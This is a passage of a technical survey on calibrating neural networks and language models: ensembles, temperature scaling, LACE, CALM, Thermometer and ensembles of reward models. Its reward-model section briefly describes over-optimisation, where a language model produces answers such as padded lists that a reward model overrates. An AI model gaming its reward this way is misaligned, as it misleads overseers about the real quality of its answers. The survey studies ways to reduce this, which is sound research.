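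The proof requires a condition called competence. Roughly, on inputs where the vote is close, the majority must be right at least as often as wrong, however one defines "close". This condition held in the ensembles that Theisen and colleagues tested. The improvement was also nearly linear in the ratio in six of eight experiments, with correlations of at least 0.96.

Their experiments suggest that the gain is small for networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. When they varied the width and batch size of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of such networks. Ensembles of 25 copies of BERT, a pretrained language network, had ratios below 1 on all seven text tasks. The networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled with HMC did not fit their training data perfectly, had ratios above 1, and gained a lot from voting.

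The theory explains this only in part. A ratio just below 1 does not guarantee a small gain, because voting can still remove 90% of the errors at a ratio of 0.9. Using the ratio as a practical test requires at least two trained networks and some labels to estimate their error. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which aims for fair classifiers when data are scarce, applies the ratio to each group separately. This could show in advance whether an ensemble is likely to help one group more than another.

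### Better single networks

Single networks have also changed since 2017, when Guo and colleagues found then-modern networks poorly calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best-calibrated were vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses the convolutional filters of a ResNet. They were better calibrated than older networks of all kinds, before and after temperature scaling, and their calibration worsened more slowly as image corruption increased.

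Larger networks within a family were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated under shift. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. After temperature scaling, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.8% to 1.9% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 13 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the network's design matters most. They infer this mainly from ruling out size and pretraining, and the families also differ in how they were trained.

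*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil and colleagues, 2023) compares 523 ImageNet classifiers, and a group of vision transformers again performed best. One of them was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach either accuracy on any share of the images, even when only its most confident predictions were counted. An earlier version of the study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), also found transformers best at recognising classes absent from their training data.

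Both studies predate current models, but in a 2025 benchmark, Lafage and colleagues also found that a pretrained vision transformer was well calibrated on its own. Their ensemble of three still made about 8% fewer errors than the single transformer. In the original ensemble paper, three Inception networks made 11% fewer errors than one. The two tests differ in many ways, but the smaller gain fits the view that ensembling helps strong networks less.

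The ensemble was also better at separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones. At a 5% error rate on the images answered, it could answer 67.6% of all images, compared with 64.2% for one transformer. The best transformer in the 2023 study could answer 80% on its own at the same error rate. That network may have been much larger or trained on better data, but the comparison shows that using a better single network can help more than ensembling.

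The ensemble was only slightly better than the single transformer at distinguishing images of unfamiliar classes from familiar ones. When the unfamiliar classes were very different, the ensemble ranked a random unfamiliar image as less certain than a random familiar one in 92.1% of cases, compared with 90.8% for the single transformer. For similar classes, the figures were 78.8% and 78.0%. Lafage and colleagues repeated all the training, including pretraining, for each member. A developer who downloads one pretrained network and fine-tunes it several times would avoid most of that training, but the members might then disagree less.

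### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble for about the cost of one network. Three of them build several members into a single set of weights:

- **BatchEnsemble** stores one shared weight matrix per layer. Each member multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix of its own. This second matrix is as large as the shared one, but it is the product of two short lists of numbers, so each member has to store only those lists.
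- **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to classify several different images at once, with a separate output for each. At test time, it receives several copies of the same image and averages the outputs.
- **Packed-Ensembles** divide one network into M narrower ones that do not exchange information. If each has α/M times the filters of the original, together they have about α²/M times its weights. With M = 4 and α = 2, that equals one ordinary network.

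The other two use a single prediction and are designed to detect inputs far from the training data. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can distort distances between inputs. It then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty also limits the distortion but keeps the ordinary last layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treats an input far from all of them as unfamiliar.

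The table gives approximate resource requirements for M members, based on the designs. The scores come from Lafage and colleagues' tests, which used three members on ImageNet and four for labelling every pixel of street scenes.

| Method | Training | Computation per prediction | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet NLL | Street-scene NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 run | 1 pass | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
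| Deep ensemble | M runs | M passes | **82.2%** | **0.65** | **0.17** |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 run | M passes, run together | – | – | 0.24 |
| MIMO | 1 run | about 1 pass | 80.6% | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1 run | about α²/M passes | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| SNGP | 1 run | about 1 pass | – | – | – |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 1 run, then fit the curves | about 1 pass | – | – | – |

None of the three substitutes with scores had a better NLL than the ordinary single network. MIMO was somewhat more useful for choosing which predictions to trust. It could classify 65.7% of the ImageNet images at a 5% error rate, and its gain over one network was nearly half that of the full ensemble.

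MIMO did better in an earlier test. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared eight methods at ImageNet scale in *What classifiers know what they don't?* and rated single MIMO networks and ordinary ensembles the two best, for both known and unknown classes. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since all methods in the street-scene test shared the same training settings. Lafage and colleagues also suspect that the networks inside their Packed-Ensemble were too small. Making them larger would help, but at α = 4 a Packed-Ensemble of four has as many weights as the deep ensemble it is meant to replace.

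## Language models: answer confidence and reward-model ensembles

Cheaper substitutes for deep ensembles matter most for large language models, because few developers can afford to train even a second one. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words and pieces of words). At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so temperature scaling applies to it directly. Ensembles are used more narrowly, as groups of reward models that score a language model's answers during training.

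### What the confidence refers to

A next-token probability applies to particular wording, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". It may give "Paris" a low probability as the first token only because its replies usually begin with "It's". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter.

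In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a language model's confidence in the meaning of a free-form answer. They sample many replies to a question, use another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each short answer occurs. If 70 of 100 replies reduce to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 70%.

A model can also state its confidence as a number, but that number is generated text and need not match any of the model's probabilities. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged whether one variable directly causes another. When they mistook a reversed relation for a direct cause, they stated a confidence of at least 80% in 84.6% of cases. Confidence computed from the logits for "yes" and "no" was no more useful, because it was often close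 to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong.

The best confidence measure depends on the task. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several on English answers from LLaMA3. On general-knowledge questions, the ECE was 13.5% for confidence averaged from token probabilities and 26.9% for stated confidence. On mathematical problems solved step by step, the order reversed, with an ECE of 18.9% for token probabilities and 12.8% for stated confidence.

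### Fitted temperature and sampling temperature

Most users know temperature as a setting for generating text. Mattei and Loureiro note that people usually adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied. The setting divides the logits by T, as temperature scaling does, but users don't fit it to labelled answers. A low setting makes replies more repeatable but not more accurate.

The sampling temperature can change the most common answer. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Paris" 40% of the time and with "It's" 60% of the time. After "It's", it continues with "Rome" 90% of the time and "Paris" 10%. At T = 1, Rome leads by 54% to 46%. At T = 2, the model begins with "Paris" 45% of the time and "It's" 55%, and after "It's" it continues with "Rome" 75% of the time and "Paris" 25%, so Paris leads by 59% to 41%. The ranking of the tokens is the same at each step, but the total probability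 of Paris is summed over two phrasings. Changing the temperature is certain to preserve the most common answer only if the answer is a single token or the model always picks the most probable next token.

### How training on preferences spoils calibration

After pretraining a language model on text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training can worsen calibration, a side effect that OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) made widely known. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after the later training.

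Pretraining minimises the NLL, which penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a model gives one of two answers 70% confidence on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the average NLL by about 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. For free-form answers, learning them requires the model to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They only partly prove that pretraining finds the adjustments, so that claim relies more on experiments.

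The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models with further training were not reliably well calibrated in any answer style. Pretrained models also became less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step. This fits the theory, because a model often cannot predict the result of a calculation before working through it.

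A simple example shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A is right with probability 0.6, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that answers A with probability p earns on average

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, so the reward favours complete confidence in an answer that is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Under the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(expected reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a calibrated confidence of 60% rises to 92%.

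Undoing this change takes a temperature of 5.9. For an easier question, on which the pretrained model was rightly 90% confident, undoing the effect of the same training would take a temperature of 4.6. The best single temperature therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, so a temperature fitted on one exam may not suit another.

### Predicting the temperature for a new task

Users often bring a language model tasks for which nobody has labelled answers. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network to predict the right temperature from the questions alone:

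1. The language model reads each question in the new task and produces its internal features.
2. The small network turns each question's features into a suggested temperature.
3. The average suggestion becomes the temperature for the whole task.

The small network learns from several labeled tasks. Training adjusts it so that its average temperature for each task gives the correct answers a high likelihood, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1. Shen and colleagues found that this non-linear network did better than linear versions, which resemble multi-domain temperature scaling. They also found that using one temperature per task calibrated language models better than using one per question.

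They report consistently better calibration than competing methods, with answering taking only about 0.5% longer. A network trained on a 7-billion-parameter chat model also improved the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The method assumes that the new task resembles the training tasks. A developer who has labelled answers from the new task could fit the temperature directly.

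*Thermometer* also explains why deep ensembles are rare for language models. Training several large models takes too much compute, and averaging over perturbations of one model, as in MC dropout, takes less but was not competitive.

### One temperature for many languages

When a model is used in many languages, the languages form hidden groups whose calibration errors a single temperature cannot correct. Zhou and colleagues measured calibration across eight model families and over 100 languages. On exam questions translated into 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the others.

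LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, but in Chinese its ECE was 42% and its accuracy only 23%. Underconfidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the accuracy, here 23 points, so the model must also have been badly overconfident on many Chinese questions. Raising the temperature would reduce that overconfidence but worsen calibration in the underconfident languages.

Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), aims to improve confidence estimates by using the network's earlier layers. A language model computes its logits from its last layer, but the same calculation also works on earlier ones. LACE uses it to find the probability that each earlier layer gives to the model's final answer. For each language, it keeps the layers that were better calibrated than the last one on validation data and averages their probabilities. Despite its name, LACE is not a deep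 ensemble, because all the layers belong to one network.

The table gives results on separate test questions from the same exams. "Shared layers" uses one set of layers for all languages. Every method except the uncorrected one includes a fitted temperature. LACE fits one temperature per language, while the other corrected methods use a single temperature for all languages.

| Model and score | Uncorrected | Temperature | Shared layers | LACE |
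|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, ECE | 22.4% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| LLaMA3, Brier score | 0.230 | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| Aya, ECE | 24.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 4.9% |
| Aya, Brier score | 0.305 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.219 |

Temperature scaling helped Aya a lot because Aya was overconfident in all languages, but it slightly raised LLaMA3's ECE. LACE did better than temperature scaling, but the comparison is partly unfair because LACE uses the language of each question and labelled examples in that language. A separate temperature for each language would be the natural baseline, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one for the last layer alone.

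The shared layers make a fairer comparison, and they still halved LLaMA3's ECE. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the last layer did, which no temperature could achieve. But on a multilingual reading test, Aya's ECE was higher with the shared layers (11.8%) than with temperature scaling alone (10.7%).

Most of LACE's improvement in Brier score came simply from using the earlier layers. Choosing the layers separately for each language mainly improved ECE, the metric for which the extra labels matter most.

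### Retraining the model

If the best temperature changes from task to task, a developer might instead change the model so that it needs less correction. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CALM, that does this by solving two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the usual NLL, with an adjustable multiplier and offset for each token's logit. The outer problem is to find the multipliers and offsets that make predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. This requires no labels, because spreading out the predictions counteracts overconfidence whatever the right answers are. The inner problem keeps the predictions from becoming uniform.

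In the tests, four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and other subjects. In the same-domain test, the developers had 2,000 such questions for training and 1,000 for calibration. In the other-domain test, they trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Model | Other domain: uncorrected | Other domain: temperature | Other domain: CALM | Same domain: temperature | Same domain: CALM |
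|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 17.8 | 25.1 | **10.5** | **2.2** | 17.5 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 9.5 | **3.8** | **2.9** | 3.8 |
| OLMo-2 | 11.2 | **6.1** | 8.8 | **5.9** | 8.6 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 27.4 | **8.2** | **5.6** | 25.3 |

With labels from the test domain, a single temperature beat CALM on all four models, by a wide margin on two. Label smoothing did slightly better than temperature scaling on OLMo-2, at 5.1%. When the two domains differed, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on two models, and CALM beat it on three of the four. Fixed temperatures showed the same weakness on corrupted images.

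CALM made its largest gain on Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. CALM's results for Mistral and Llama-3.1 also varied considerably between training runs. Jin and colleagues claim the best class-by-class calibration on OLMo-2 in the other domain, but temperature scaling has the lower error in their own figures, at 0.081 against 0.091.

They also tested free-form answers, training on one set of trivia questions and testing on another. CALM reduced the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, but this comparison did not include a fitted temperature. For multiple-choice tasks, 1,000 labelled questions from the new domain helped more than a more elaborate method without them.

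### When the wrong output ranks first

Changing the temperature cannot correct a model that ranks the wrong next token first. Suppose a user asks a model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, but the model assigns 20% to A, 70% to B and 10% to an invalid reply. At T = 3, these become 30%, 46% and 24%. A becomes more likely, but so does the invalid reply, and B remains more likely than A at any temperature.

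*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for random numbers from specified distributions. Calibration here means that the outputs follow the requested distribution, so the results don't measure whether a model's confidence matches the accuracy of its answers.

Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others, with three parameter settings each. One version of the fine-tuning used the exact target probability of every next token, and the other used numbers drawn from the target distribution. For the temperature baseline, they sampled each original model at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. They chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, an advantage that users would not have.

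The error in the table is the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target, divided by the width of the target's central 90%.

| Model | Original, T = 1 | Best temperature per prompt | Trained on exact probabilities | Trained on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | **0.182** | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.590 | 0.280 | **0.242** | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.133 | **0.097** | 0.116 |
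| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.149 | **0.112** |

The best temperature setting did worse than both fine-tuned versions on ten of the 12 models, all but the smallest Qwen and Gemma models. Some gaps are uncertain, since the confidence intervals for Qwen3-14B overlap. But the comparison also excludes invalid replies, which favours adjusting the temperature. At T = 3, the setting most often chosen as best, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time.

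Fine-tuning reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a short arithmetic test from 62% to 2% or 3%, perhaps because the model had learned to answer without reasoning first. When someone can write down the distribution, an ordinary random number generator can sample from it exactly and with less compute.

### Ensembles of reward models

Preference training often uses a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for human judges. It gives each answer a score r and learns from people's comparisons by fitting

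P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Platt scaling. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, and some of those answers score well only because the reward model overrates them. This is over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls. It is a dataset shift caused by the training itself, because the answers become less and less like those that people compared.

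When an answer exploits the faults of one reward model, other reward models may score it differently. Three common ways to combine the scores are to take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these methods to three invented answers.

| Answer | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
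| Plain and correct | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Oddly worded | 9, 8, 2, 2, 2 | 4.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Padded list | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 | 3 |

The mean ranks the oddly worded answer above the correct one, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. All three rules put the padded list first, because every member makes the same mistake. The members' scores also need a common zero point, because adding 5 to all of one member's scores can change the lowest score and the variance without changing that member's preferences.

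Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the cautious rules with a single reward model. They measured real quality with a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and repeated the tests with 25% of the preference labels wrong. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the cautious rules practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved quality by up to 70%. When they trained the language model on the scores, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original model prevented it. Because a model supplied the correct judgements, the tests could not detect mistakes that reward models in general make about people.

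The earlier *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reported less encouraging results. Its ensemble members all started from one pretrained language model and differed in the random initialization of their final layer and in their samples of the training data. Their combined predictions were well calibrated, but their disagreement was only weakly correlated with their errors. Using disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining had made the members too similar.

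The arithmetic of shared errors supports them. Let each of M members have errors with variance v, and let the correlation between any two members' errors be ρ. Then

error variance of the average = v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

expected variance between members = v × (1 − ρ)

When the errors of five ensemble members have a correlation of 0.9, the average still has 92% of a single member's error variance, but the members' disagreement reflects only 10% of it. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 60% and 50%. Lower correlation therefore makes the average more accurate and the disagreement more informative.

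Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of separately pretrained reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Reward models that did about equally well on ordinary test comparisons could score a language model's outputs very differently once it had been trained against one of them. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models generalised better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and both did better than single reward models.

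Neither kind of ensemble eliminated over-optimisation. For instance, language models trained to be helpful increasingly wrote their answers as lists, which all the ensemble members overrated. Separate pretraining cannot remove an error that comes from the preference data, since every member learns from the same comparisons.

The 2026 study of causal judgements by Kumar and colleagues more recently tested agreement between separately pretrained models, although on facts instead of rewards. It used models from five families and measured confidence as the share of models that gave the same answer. On average, this measure was better calibrated than stated or logit-based confidence, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same was true of one model's agreement with itself across five wordings of the question, and neither advantage was statistically significant after correction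 for multiple comparisons. The study therefore provides only weak support for preferring separate models.

### Ensembles of adapters

Most developers cannot afford to pretrain five large language models, but fine-tuning one model five times can be cheap. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin matrices eight numbers wide, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An ensemble can then store one copy of the language model and several of these small additions, called adapters.

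*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that ensembles of LoRA adapters consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates over a single adapter. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one adapter, then places a Gaussian distribution over its weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. It reports considerably better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning and better calibration than LoRA ensembles.

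That result is plausible when fine-tuning data are scarce. The adapters can all fit a small training set with near certainty, so their predictions agree, whereas the bell curve includes weights that fit it less closely. Both methods leave the pretrained weights fixed, so neither captures uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining. Adapters for reward models have the same limitation, and their errors are likely to be highly correlated for the reason Gleave and Irving suspected.

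### What hidden logits rule out

Many of the most capable models are available only through a provider that returns text. Outsiders cannot run *Thermometer*, LACE or CALM on such a model, because the first two need its internal values and CALM has to change its weights. Temperature scaling needs only the probabilities of the answer options, because their logarithms can replace the logits, as they do for an ensemble's average.

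If the provider returns no probabilities either, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 replies, an answer with a probability of 80% will usually make up 72% to 88% of the replies, which is precise enough to detect severe overconfidence. But an answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from all 100 replies 37% of the time, and if it is the right answer, the estimated NLL is infinite. The counts also depend on the sampling temperature and on any filtering by the provider, so a tester may be unable to tell whether overconfidence comes from the model or its settings.

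Stated confidence can always be compared with accuracy, and a developer with labelled answers can correct it as Platt scaling corrects a score. The correction applies only to the stated numbers and gives no information about the model's own probabilities. Reward-model ensembles are harder to check from outside because users see neither the members nor their scores, so they cannot tell whether the members disagreed about the kind of answer they are reading.
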